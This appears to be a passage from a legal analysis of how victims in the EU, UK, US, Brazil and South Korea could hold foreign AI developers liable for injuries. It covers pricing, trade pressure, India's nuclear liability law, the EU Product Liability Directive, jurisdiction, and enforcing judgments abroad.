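Klerman suggests that a manufacturer selling through a national chain could still vary its prices by state, by charging the chain enough to cover the state where liability is highest and refunding part of the price for units sold elsewhere. But tracking every sale costs money. If a product seldom injures anyone, or if the courts differ little, separate prices are not worth the expense, and Klerman concedes that states are then tempted again to be too generous to plaintiffs. Based on studies of other legal changes, Klerman expects prices to differ between states by only 1 or 2%.

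AI developers do not seem to vary their API prices by country, although this should be easier for them than for lawnmower makers because they usually know where a customer's bill goes. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a list in force from August 31, gives the same dollar prices for each model to customers everywhere. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends in and $50 per million that the model produces. Customers pay 10% more to have the processing done only in the United States or in a particular region, but that surcharge depends on where the computers are, not on where the model might hurt someone. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same surcharge for regional processing with the company's newer models. Large customers may negotiate other terms privately, so the lists do not rule out local prices for them.

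Consumer subscription prices vary more. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) lists ChatGPT Go, a low-cost subscription, at $8 a month in the United States, with local prices in some markets. It cost 8 euros in Germany, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings cheaper subscription tier "Go" to more markets*. In India it launched at 399 rupees, which Malik (2025) converted to $4.57 in *OpenAI Channels Netflix Playbook, Introduces Budget ChatGPT Tier In India First*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rolls Out Low-Cost ‘ChatGPT Go’ for Indian Users* links the Indian price to concerns about affordability.

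OpenAI sets different prices in different countries according to what people can pay. These prices show no sign of a charge for local liability, but a 2% liability premium on an $8 subscription would be only 16 cents, too little to distinguish from the effects of exchange rates and rounding. Developers may also expect to pay so little in liability abroad that they have no cost to add to the price.

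Klerman's reply works even less well for people who pay nothing. OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT, and a 2% price increase on it would raise no money. OpenAI could show those users more advertising or give them fewer messages, but those are imprecise ways to pass on a legal cost. A software company can also buy API access at the worldwide price and sell its product in a country with harsh courts. For now, then, local prices do little to restrain an importing country that wants to award too much in damages, though the difficulty of collecting them does restrain it.

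### Free-riding, small markets and access

Klerman also explains how a country could end up with too little liability. Because manufacturers usually design one product for many markets, a single state could abolish product liability, get lower prices, and still benefit from the safety that lawsuits elsewhere encourage. Its residents would lose their compensation, but they would save more than that through lower prices, because liability adds lawyers' fees to prices as well as compensation. If every state did this, manufacturers would lose the incentive that liability gives them to make products safer.

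Klerman doubts that it would happen. Prices do not fall by the full cost of liability when manufacturers charge the same price in every state, and people who fear a large loss may prefer compensation to a slightly cheaper product. He suggests that the temptation to be too generous and the temptation to free-ride may roughly cancel out, but admits that nobody can know whether they do. There is no obvious reason for the two to be equally strong.

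With AI, free-riding would spare a country a dispute with a developer, but it would save little on price, since most prices are worldwide. A small country can rely on reforms in larger markets, as the home country did in the worked example, and its own reform would barely change the developer's total liability. A small country also has more to lose, because a developer may withdraw from a market of two million people over a legal risk that it would accept in a market of two hundred million.

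Governments know that they have few substitutes for the leading models. Anthropic's price list marks its Claude Mythos models as having "limited availability", so buyers cannot count on getting the strongest models even if they are willing to pay. A health ministry that hopes for early access has a reason not to be the first to sue. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, make losing access less of a threat, but a country that switches to them may no longer have a developer that can correct the model.

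Governments also want data centres, and harsh liability can discourage developers from building them. Local courts can seize a data centre, so building one in a country increases the share of that country's judgments that a developer expects to pay. Krauss argues that harsh liability should not drive factories out of a state, since a manufacturer is equally liable for accidents there wherever it builds the product, but this holds only between American states, not between countries. A government that wants the investment may have to promise lenient treatment to get it. Governments have made such promises when they badly needed a product. Many agreed, for example, to cover the liability of COVID-19 vaccine makers.

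### Trade pressure

The home country can also press for leniency on its companies' behalf. The United States put a rule limiting liability into the USMCA, its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which took effect in July 2020. Article 19.17 bars the three countries from treating an online service as the author of information it stores or transmits when they decide who is liable for harm related to that information. The rule resembles the American law that protects social media companies from suits over what their users post.

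The protection does not apply when the service itself created or developed the information, even in part. That exception probably covers much of what a chatbot writes. When ChatGPT falsely linked the Australian mayor to a bribery scandal, no other user had posted the accusation. A developer could still argue that it only passed on material from a website its model had searched or a document a deployer had supplied. The negotiators finished the text before chatbots of this kind existed, and it does not settle that question. The article also does not cover physical injuries that have little to do with information, such as a crash caused by a driving system.

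Threats outside any treaty may matter more. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines and regulations burden American companies. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. In August he threatened countries that kept such taxes or rules with further tariffs and limits on chip exports.

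These threats concerned taxes and regulation. Ordinary injury law is a less convenient target because it covers domestic companies too, and judges apply it case by case. A new statute imposing strict liability on developers of the most advanced models would be an easier target. In nearly every importing country, all of those developers are foreign and most are American, so the US government could easily present the statute as a tax on American companies. A government that wants to avoid this has a reason to rely on general product law, even if a special statute would suit AI better.

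### India's nuclear liability law

India went further than almost any other country in making foreign suppliers of a dangerous technology liable for harm on its territory, but it dropped the policy after fifteen years.

The law grew out of the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, when gas leaked from a pesticide plant and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. American courts sent the victims' claims back to India under *forum non conveniens*, and in 1989 the company settled for $470 million, which many Indians considered far too little. In June 2010, while parliament was considering a bill on nuclear liability, an Indian court sentenced seven former managers of the plant to two years in prison each. The light punishment caused an outcry, and members of parliament did not want foreign suppliers to escape so easily again.

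International nuclear treaties make a plant's operator liable for an accident. The operator can recover the money only from a supplier whose contract allows it or from a person who meant to cause the damage. India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 also made the operator liable to victims, up to 15 billion rupees (then roughly $320 million). But section 17(b) let the operator recover from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard service had caused the accident. Section 46 preserved claims under other laws, and suppliers feared that victims would use it to sue them directly, with no cap.

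Foreign suppliers had expected a large market because a 2008 agreement between India and the United States had opened the country to them. After the Act, the American companies GE and Westinghouse built no reactors there, and plans for six French reactors at Jaitapur, on the west coast, remained under negotiation for years. Russia continued building at Kudankulam, in the south, a project it had begun before the Act. Indian component manufacturers also objected to section 17(b).

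The government first tried to reassure suppliers without amending the Act. Rules issued in 2011 limited how much an operator could recover from a supplier and for how long. In 2015 Indian insurers set up a pool to cover the risk, and the government published its view that victims could not use section 46 against suppliers. In 2016 India ratified an international convention on compensation for nuclear damage. The American and French projects still did not start. In December 2025 parliament replaced the Act with the SHANTI Act, which drops the operator's right to recover for defective equipment and opens nuclear power to private companies.

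India's reactor projects also faced obstacles other than liability. The Fukushima accident in 2011 made reactors harder to sell everywhere, Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, the French reactors were expensive, and people near the proposed sites protested. Nobody can tell how many reactors India would have built under the usual liability rules. But successive governments thought the law damaging enough to spend a decade working around it, and there is no sign that it led any supplier to make a reactor safer.

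The capped claim was small compared with the price of a reactor, which runs to billions of dollars, so suppliers were probably more afraid of section 46 and of setting a precedent. Almost everywhere else they owed victims nothing. AI developers, by contrast, already face injury claims at home and in many other countries, so one more country with ordinary product liability changes little for them. They also have users and revenue in the importing country before any dispute begins, whereas a reactor supplier can refuse to sign the contract. An importing country would come closest to India's position if, before a developer entered its market, it imposed uncapped liability that no other country had.

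## Which rules let a victim hold a foreign AI developer liable

Most claims against foreign AI developers will probably rest on general product law, because it attracts less trade pressure than a special AI statute. The European Union has rewritten its product law to cover AI. Suppose a patient in Cologne asks an American chatbot about her medicine. The chatbot, which runs on computers in the United States, tells her to double the dose, and she ends up in hospital. To make the developer pay, she needs a law that gives her a claim and a court with power over the company she sues.

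### A claim under the EU's new product law

The victim's claim would come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Each member state has to write the directive's rules into its own law by December 9, 2026.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after December 8. A chatbot that Europeans could already use in November stays under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A hosted model may not stay under that directive for long, because an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release.

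The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product. Under its preamble, this holds whether people install the software or use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. But the preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and the developer may argue that advice about a dose is information.

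A developer could cite a 2021 decision of the EU's highest court. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice had nothing to do with the physical paper.

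The patient can argue with good reason that a chatbot's answer, unlike a sentence somebody wrote for a newspaper, comes from the operation of the software, and that the software is the product. The preamble also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But courts have yet to apply the new rules, and a developer with billions of conversations at stake will contest the point. The same dispute would not arise for someone hit by a delivery robot.

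The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. Whether victims also receive money for pain and suffering depends on national law. The reform removes Germany's €85 million cap on a manufacturer's liability for all the injuries from one defect, which matters for AI because one flaw in a model can injure many people.

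Much of the harm that AI does is not covered. Victims cannot claim for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination alone, and companies cannot claim for their own losses at all. If a chatbot falsely accuses a German mayor of bribery, or an AI agent breaks into a firm's network, the victim has to rely on another law. Ordinary German negligence law is of limited use for financial loss because it mainly protects health, property and similar rights.

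Member states may not make these rules stricter or more lenient. A German legislature could not use product liability law to follow Judge Neely's example and shift the burden of proof further against foreign companies, but each country still decides how to calculate compensation.

### Proving that the model was defective

Under the directive, a product is defective if it meets the usual test for a defect or lacks safety that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use and misuse, and the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes does not settle whether it is defective, because under the preamble a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The developer can point out that releasing a better model later does not prove that the earlier one was defective.

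Without the developer's evidence, the patient would struggle to explain why a model gave a dangerous answer. The directive therefore lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or records of the conversation, if she presents enough to make her claim plausible. The order can cover documents that the developer has to compile specially, but it must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. German courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure than American ones.

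A judge in Cologne cannot have an office in San Francisco searched, but the developer still has a strong reason to cooperate. If it fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect in these situations:

- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Parts of the EU's AI Act could qualify.
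- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- Proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, especially for technical reasons, and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

If technical complexity makes it too hard to prove that the defect caused the injury, it is also enough to show that it likely did. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works. Courts also presume causation when a defect has been established and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

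The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but businesses still dislike them. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on how courts should use them. The presumptions could raise a developer's liability share considerably by helping victims win.

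### What the developer can say in its defence

A manufacturer of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The European Union removes this defence for software that is still under the manufacturer's control, and for missing updates necessary for safety. A developer can change a hosted model at any time, so it will rarely have this defence. The developer's position is less clear for an open-weight model, because it can publish a new version but cannot make anyone install it.

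The developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. The developer's own knowledge does not matter. For a hosted model, the relevant period includes the time after release, which gives developers a reason to follow research on models they have already sold. This defence will not help much in the patient's case, since chatbots are well known to sometimes give wrong medical advice. It would help most with a kind of failure that nobody had seen before. The directive may therefore do least to encourage precautions against new dangers, which are among those that most worry AI safety researchers. Member states can remove the defence for particular categories of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

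The developer owes the victim the full amount even if another person's act contributed to the injury. Suppose a chatbot helped a gunman plan an attack in Germany. If the victims' families showed that the chatbot was defective and that the defect contributed to the deaths, the developer could not reduce what it owed them by blaming the gunman. A victim's own carelessness can reduce the award, so the patient would probably be asked why she did not consult a doctor.

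The victim does not waive her claim by clicking "I agree", because contract terms that limit or exclude liability to the injured person have no effect. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. Her right normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years after it if the injury is slow to appear.

### Models that anyone can download

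The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a small model for other researchers would normally qualify. Whether the exemption covers large companies' open-weight models is much less certain.

Posting software on a public repository counts as supplying it to the market only if the company does so in the course of a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial. So does asking for personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service may well be acting commercially too, but this is not clear from the text.

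It is also unclear what counts as open source. The preamble describes open-source software as software whose source code is open and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Many developers publish a model's parameters but not its training data or training code, and some restrict how the model may be used. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

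The exemption does not protect a company that builds the model into a commercial product, even if it protects the developer. If a German firm adapts a Chinese open-weight model and sells it to clinics as a medical assistant, the firm is the assistant's manufacturer and is liable for defects in the model. If the developer released the model outside any commercial activity, a patient harmed by a defect can claim only from the German firm, which did not train the model.

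### Who is liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU

The American developer is liable under the directive wherever it is based, but the directive also adds defendants inside the EU:

| Possible defendant | When it is liable | Who this might be for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | Whenever its product is defective | The developer of a chatbot, or a German company that sells a medical app |
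| Manufacturer of a component | If its component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer put it there or agreed to it | The developer whose model runs inside the German app |
| Importer | If the manufacturer is outside the EU | Whoever first supplies the foreign model in the EU |
| Authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU | A person in the EU whom the developer has appointed to act for it |
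| Fulfilment service provider | If there is no importer or representative in the EU | Probably nobody, since these companies store, pack and send goods |
| Distributor, or in some cases an online platform | If the victim cannot identify any of the above in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month | A software reseller, or perhaps an app store |

If several parties are liable, the patient can claim the whole amount from any one of them. If she had used the German company's app, she could sue that company in Cologne without involving the American developer. The developer could defend itself by showing that the app's design or the German company's instructions caused the defect.

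Her actual case is harder because she used the developer's own website. The directive defines an importer as anyone who "places a product from a third country on the Union market", which means supplying it there for the first time. If the American developer does this itself over the internet, either there is no importer or the developer is its own importer, and in both cases she has no one in the EU to sue. The rule was designed for goods that someone has to ship to Europe and sell there.

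An authorised representative may fill the gap. The AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint one before they offer a general-purpose model there, except for some open models. The representative keeps documents and deals with regulators. But the product directive covers anyone in the EU with a written mandate to act for a manufacturer in specified tasks, and its preamble refers to tasks under other EU legislation. A representative under the AI Act probably fits this description, though it could argue that its mandate concerns the model rather than the finished chatbot.

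A European subsidiary would further strengthen the patient's position. Under OpenAI's European terms, OpenAI Ireland provides ChatGPT in most of Europe. If the Irish company is the first to supply the American product in the EU, it is an importer and is liable for a defect as if it had made the chatbot. The Irish company might reply that its American parent releases the product and that it is only a distributor. Courts would then have to look beyond the contract to determine who actually supplies the service.

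### Which court can hear the case, and whose law it applies

Brussels I, the EU regulation on jurisdiction, mostly covers defendants domiciled in the EU. Article 6 leaves other defendants to each member state's own rules, with a few exceptions. So German law decides whether a court in Cologne can hear a case against a company in San Francisco. Section 32 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure gives jurisdiction over a wrongful act to the court in the place where it was committed, and German judges read this to include the place of the injury. A patient injured in Cologne can therefore sue there.

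If the victim has an account with the developer, she may also be able to use one of the exceptions in Brussels I. It lets a consumer sue a business in her own country, wherever the business is based, if the business directs its activities there and the dispute is about their contract. In *Reliantco* (2020), the EU's highest court held that the exception can cover a tort claim inseparable from the contract. A pedestrian hit by a robot has no contract with the developer, so she depends on national rules, which differ between member states.

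If the patient sues an Irish subsidiary instead, Brussels I applies in full. She can sue in Ireland, where the company is domiciled, or in Germany, where the harm occurred. A German judgment against the subsidiary is enforceable in Ireland without a separate procedure. The judgment does not bind the American parent, which is a separate company. To sue the parent in Germany as well, she would have to establish jurisdiction under German law, because the rule that lets claimants join several defendants in one court only covers defendants domiciled in the EU.

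Neither company could expect the court to send the case to California. German law has no doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, and the EU's highest court ruled in *Owusu v. Jackson* (2005) that judges with jurisdiction under Brussels I may not decline a case on the ground that a court outside the EU is better placed to hear it. Owusu, a British man, had been paralysed in a diving accident in Jamaica, and the ruling required the English courts to hear his claim against a defendant who lived in England.

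The court then has to decide which country's law applies. Article 5 of Rome II, another EU regulation, has a special rule for products. If the injured person and the defendant live in the same country, its law governs. Otherwise the court tries the following in order:

1. the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was marketed there;
2. the law of the country where the product was acquired, if it was marketed there;
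3. the law of the country where the damage occurred, if it was marketed there.

If a defendant shows that it could not reasonably have foreseen the marketing of such a product in that country, the law of its own country applies instead. Another exception covers cases that are clearly more closely connected with a different country.

The patient lives in Germany, and the developer offers its chatbot there, so German law governs her claim. A contract term choosing California law would not change this, because Rome II allows a choice of law before an injury only in freely negotiated agreements between businesses. The developer has a better argument if it blocked German users and she got around the block, because it could deny marketing the chatbot in Germany.

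Under European law, the patient can therefore bring a claim in a German court, under German law, even if no defendant is in Europe. A local defendant mainly makes damages easier to collect and the case quicker to start, since serving court papers on a company in the United States requires translations and usually the help of American authorities.

### Late laws, and harms the directive leaves out

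A patient cannot rely on the directive itself against a company. If a country misses the deadline for putting it into national law, its courts must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay, but this does not change the developer's incentives.

According to Faegre Drinker, the 27 member states were at very different stages of adopting new product liability laws in 2026. Hungary had adopted its law in December 2025. Germany's parliament was due to vote on October 8, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that week that the law had passed. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, confirms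 that it covers apps and AI systems from December 9. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. For some time, a patient in Salzburg may therefore have a weaker claim than a patient in Munich over the same chatbot.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. These rules would have made national claims easier to prove, including claims by companies and by people who had suffered discrimination, without creating a new kind of liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

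The withdrawal is still controversial. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate that split the parties supporting the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, and argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which do not yet apply.

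The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats an AI system that injures someone much as it treats a charger that does. The main things it leaves out are financial loss, discrimination and harm to companies. The AI Act does not entitle a job applicant to compensation if a biased model rejects her, so she would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

### The United Kingdom's proposals

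The United Kingdom left the EU before the reform and still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which derives from the older European rules, according to Freshfields' *UK product liability reform* (2025). In *Product liability*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes concerns that the Act's focus on tangible products is out of date. Its consultation opened on October 8, 2026 and runs until January 14, 2027.

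The Law Commission's provisional proposals resemble the EU directive in many ways. AI systems would be products however they reach the user, and victims could recover damages for lost data. The Law Commission would also count the design features of social media platforms as products. Courts could presume a defect in cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties", which sounds narrower than the EU's "excessive difficulties".

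Victims would also be able to sue online marketplaces, fulfilment companies and authorised representatives in the UK. The representatives would be of little use against AI developers unless other legislation required developers to appoint them, as the AI Act does in the EU. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and parliament would then have to legislate, so a British victim cannot rely on these changes soon.

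The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the law to target developers more directly. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it says developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm.

### The United States as an importer

Americans also use foreign AI, especially Chinese models. In one respect, a foreign manufacturer is better protected in the United States than in Germany, even though American product law is famous for large awards. The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits a state court's power over a company from outside the state, and an injury in the state is not enough by itself to give the court that power.

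The Supreme Court has struggled to decide how much contact a foreign company must have with a state before it can be sued there. In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), a motorcyclist in California blamed an accident on a burst tyre and sued the Taiwanese maker of the inner tube. That company sought a contribution from Asahi, the Japanese maker of the tube's valve. The motorcyclist settled, leaving only the claim between the two Asian companies. The justices held that it would be unreasonable to make Asahi defend itself in California, but could not agree on whether it had enough contact with the state. Four thought it was enough that Asahi knew its components regularly ended up there. Four others wanted evidence that Asahi had aimed at the Californian market, for example by advertising there or designing the valve for it.

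A Chinese developer whose model runs inside another company's app is in a position like Asahi's. The developer may know that the app has users in California but have done nothing to attract them.

*J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) left an injured American without a remedy in his own state. Robert Nicastro lost four fingers to a metal-cutting machine at a New Jersey scrapyard. The machine's British manufacturer had sold it through an independent distributor in Ohio, which later went bankrupt. The manufacturer wanted customers anywhere in the United States and sent officials to trade fairs there, but at most four of its machines had reached New Jersey. Six of the nine justices found, for different reasons, that New Jersey's courts had no power over the manufacturer. Four required the company to have targeted New Jersey itself. The other two relied on the small number of sales and preferred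 not to make a general rule, partly because they did not know how it would affect companies that sell over the internet.

The dissenters objected that a manufacturer could now sell to the whole country through a distributor and avoid the courts of each state. A developer in Hangzhou that lets anyone download its model could also argue that these courts lack jurisdiction over it, because it has aimed at no state in particular.

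A developer with a popular app is in a weaker position after *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). Ford accepted that it did a lot of business in Montana and Minnesota, but argued that it could not be sued there because it had first sold the cars involved elsewhere. The court unanimously rejected this argument because Ford had advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states, and the injuries were related to that business. A Chinese company that signs up subscribers and earns money throughout Montana could probably be sued there too.

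Even then, a victim has to persuade the court that the model is a product. American courts disagree about this, and Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) mentions an online gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another. There is also not always an importer to sue instead. Many states shield sellers who did not make the product, though several lift this protection if the court cannot reach the manufacturer.

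### Bills that would require an agent

Congress could solve much of the jurisdiction problem by making foreign manufacturers agree to be sued. The Foreign Manufacturers Legal Accountability Act, which members of Congress introduced several times from 2009 onwards, would have done this for medicines, consumer goods, chemicals and other products. Its supporters pointed to American homeowners who had struggled to sue the makers of defective Chinese drywall.

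The bill, which never became law, would have required manufacturers above a minimum size to register an agent in a state with a substantial connection to their imports. The agent would have accepted court papers, avoiding months of delay in serving them abroad. By registering, a manufacturer would also have agreed that courts in that state could hear claims against it. Importers could not have brought in a manufacturer's goods until it had registered.

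Opponents argued that a duty imposed only on foreign companies might break trade rules against discrimination, and that other countries could impose the same duty on American exporters. They also expected small suppliers, particularly makers of components, to stop selling to the United States rather than risk lawsuits. Supporters could answer that American manufacturers can already be sued in American courts, so the bill would only put their foreign competitors in the same position. That is a good answer on fairness, but other countries might still retaliate and suppliers might still leave.

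The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and give victims a federal claim against developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A foreign developer would have to designate an agent in the United States to receive court papers before making its system available there.

The federal claim might matter more than the agent. Under an existing procedural rule, a federal court hearing a federal claim can consider a foreign company's contacts with the whole country if no single state's courts have power over it. A victim could then sue a company that targeted the American market as a whole, as the manufacturer in *Nicastro* did. The Supreme Court also held in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) that the Constitution limits federal courts' power over foreign defendants less tightly than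 it limits state courts' power, which gives Congress more room to pass such laws.

A duty to appoint an agent is harder to enforce for AI than for drywall, because customs officers can stop a container of drywall at a port, but a hosted model never passes through one. The government would have to act against the developer's website, payments or local partners, and even this would come too late for an open-weight model that had already been downloaded.

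### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil's 1990 Consumer Defence Code makes manufacturers, "national or foreign", and importers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. A parallel rule covers defective services, including those that come with inadequate information about their risks. A patient suing over a chatbot therefore does not have to show that it is a product or that anyone imported it. Bystanders have the same rights as customers, judges can reverse the burden of proof when a claim is plausible, and consumers who live in Brazil can sue there.

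Brazilian authorities have also shown that they can insist on a local representative. In 2024 the Supreme Court blocked the social network X nationwide for more than a month after the company ignored court orders and failed to name a legal representative. The court restored access after X appointed one and paid its fines. A country with a smaller market would have less leverage over a foreign company.

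South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires foreign AI companies above certain revenue or user thresholds to appoint a representative in the country. The representative submits safety documents and deals with the ministry. A company that fails to appoint one can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The Act does not make the representative liable to injured people.

A Korean victim has to rely on the country's Product Liability Act, which covers manufactured "movables". These include software inside a robot but probably not a chatbot on a website. Korean courts can hear a claim over an injury that happens in Korea, so a patient in the same position in Seoul could sue the American developer there. She would probably have to prove that the developer had been careless, without the presumptions that help the patient in Cologne.

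## Whether a judgment can be collected from a developer abroad

Suppose the patient in Cologne wins, and the German court orders the American developer to pay her €200,000. If the developer refuses, she can have bailiffs seize something it owns in Germany, or she can ask a court where it has more property, most likely in California, to enforce the German judgment. Enforcement there depends on *recognition*, meaning the American court accepts the judgment without retrying the case.

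### Property within reach

An AI developer needs to own very little in the countries where it sells, because its models often run on rented computers and its users pay online. A court there can still seize a bank account, a locally registered trademark, or money that local customers owe the developer. If a German hospital owes €300,000 for a month of API use, the court can order the hospital to pay part of that sum to a patient who has won a judgment against the developer. Customers who pay in advance owe nothing that a court could seize, and a developer that expects to be sued can insist on advance payment.

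It is much easier to collect from a developer with European subsidiaries. If the judgment is against the Irish subsidiary that provides the chatbot, the patient can collect from everything that company owns. If it is only against the American parent, she usually can't collect from the subsidiary, because the two are separate companies. Villagers in Ecuador who held a $9.5 billion pollution judgment against Chevron tried to collect from its Canadian subsidiary, but Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected their claim in 2018. (A New York court had found that their lawyer obtained the judgment by fraud.) However, a court may be able to seize licence fees or dividends that a subsidiary owes its parent, because these belong to the parent.

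A company with a large European business can rarely ignore an order to pay. In September 2026 Ireland's data protection authority fined Google €403 million over location data and gave it six months to change its practices (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*). Two months earlier the EU's highest court had upheld a €4.1 billion competition fine from 2018 (Law360, *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*). Google fought that older fine in the European courts for eight years rather than ignoring it.

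### The Hague Judgments Convention

When a developer has no local property, the victim needs a court in another country to enforce the judgment. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is the broadest treaty that requires courts to do this. It binds the EU (except Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra, according to *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The United States signed in March 2022 but has not ratified, and China is not on the list. The Convention therefore does not help the patient in Cologne, or anyone else with a judgment against an American or Chinese developer. It could help a British patient with a judgment against Mistral, a developer in Paris.

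Under HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), the French court may not reconsider whether the British court decided the case correctly. But the judgment has to pass several tests:

- **Subject.** The Convention does not cover defamation, privacy, intellectual property or administrative matters, so it is no use for collecting a regulator's fine.
- **Connection.** The case or the defendant must have one of a list of links with Britain.
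- **Fairness.** The French court may refuse if the defendant had no proper notice, if the claimant won by fraud, or if enforcement would be "manifestly incompatible" with French public policy.
- **Timing.** The Convention must already have been in effect between the two countries when the lawsuit began.

The test of connection is the main obstacle for victims of AI. Article 5(1)(j) covers death, physical injury and damage to property, but only if "the act or omission directly causing such harm" occurred in the country that gave the judgment, regardless of where the harm occurred. Mistral designs and trains its models mainly in France, so the act that injured the British patient probably occurred there, and her judgment would then fail the test.

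She could reply that Mistral failed to warn British users and that this omission occurred in Britain. A pedestrian hit by a robot in Leeds could argue that the robot's movement was the direct cause. Both arguments have some chance of succeeding, but if failing to warn people in a country always counted as an omission there, the restriction would exclude almost no products.

The judgment can still qualify if Mistral argued the merits in Britain without contesting jurisdiction in time, though a well-advised developer will contest it from the start. It can also qualify if the claim arose from the activities of a British branch. A subsidiary doesn't count, because it is a separate legal person. A paying user might be able to base her claim on her contract instead, but a bystander has no contract.

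The Convention mainly helps victims of injuries caused by a product's design if they sue where the developer works. These victims need it least, since the developer's property is usually there too. Weil has in mind a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments, but ratification by the United States would not create one. The contracting states would also have to change Article 5 to accept judgments from the place of injury, at least when the defendant sold its product there. Article 18 also lets a country exclude a specific matter if it has a "strong interest" in doing so, and a developer's home country could try to exclude AI.

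Article 10 of the Convention lets a court refuse to enforce damages that do not compensate for an actual loss. If a British court awarded £200,000 in compensation and £2 million in punitive damages, a French court could enforce the first sum and refuse the second. Where courts used this power, the extra damages Weil proposes for near misses could not be collected under the Convention.

The Convention allows a country to enforce more foreign judgments under its own law than the Convention requires. A French court could still enforce the British judgment under ordinary French rules. Enforcement in the United States and China likewise depends on domestic law.

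### Recognition in the United States

Although the United States is not a party to the Convention, most states have adopted one of two model acts, from 1962 and 2005, which require their courts to recognise a final foreign judgment for a sum of money unless an exception applies. Under Florida's act, courts must refuse recognition on three grounds and may refuse it on eight others, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2011). They must refuse if the foreign courts are biased or lack due process, if the court had no jurisdiction over the defendant, or if it had no jurisdiction over the subject of the case. They may refuse for reasons that include fraud and conflict with the state's public policy.

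The Cologne judgment should pass these tests in California. German courts are impartial, the award is compensation, and a developer that sells subscriptions throughout Germany has plenty of contact with the country. American judges usually check the foreign court's jurisdiction against American standards, so a Chinese or American developer would have a better defence if a German firm had merely downloaded its open-weight model. Even in an easy case, legal fees in California could use up much of a €200,000 award if the developer resisted.

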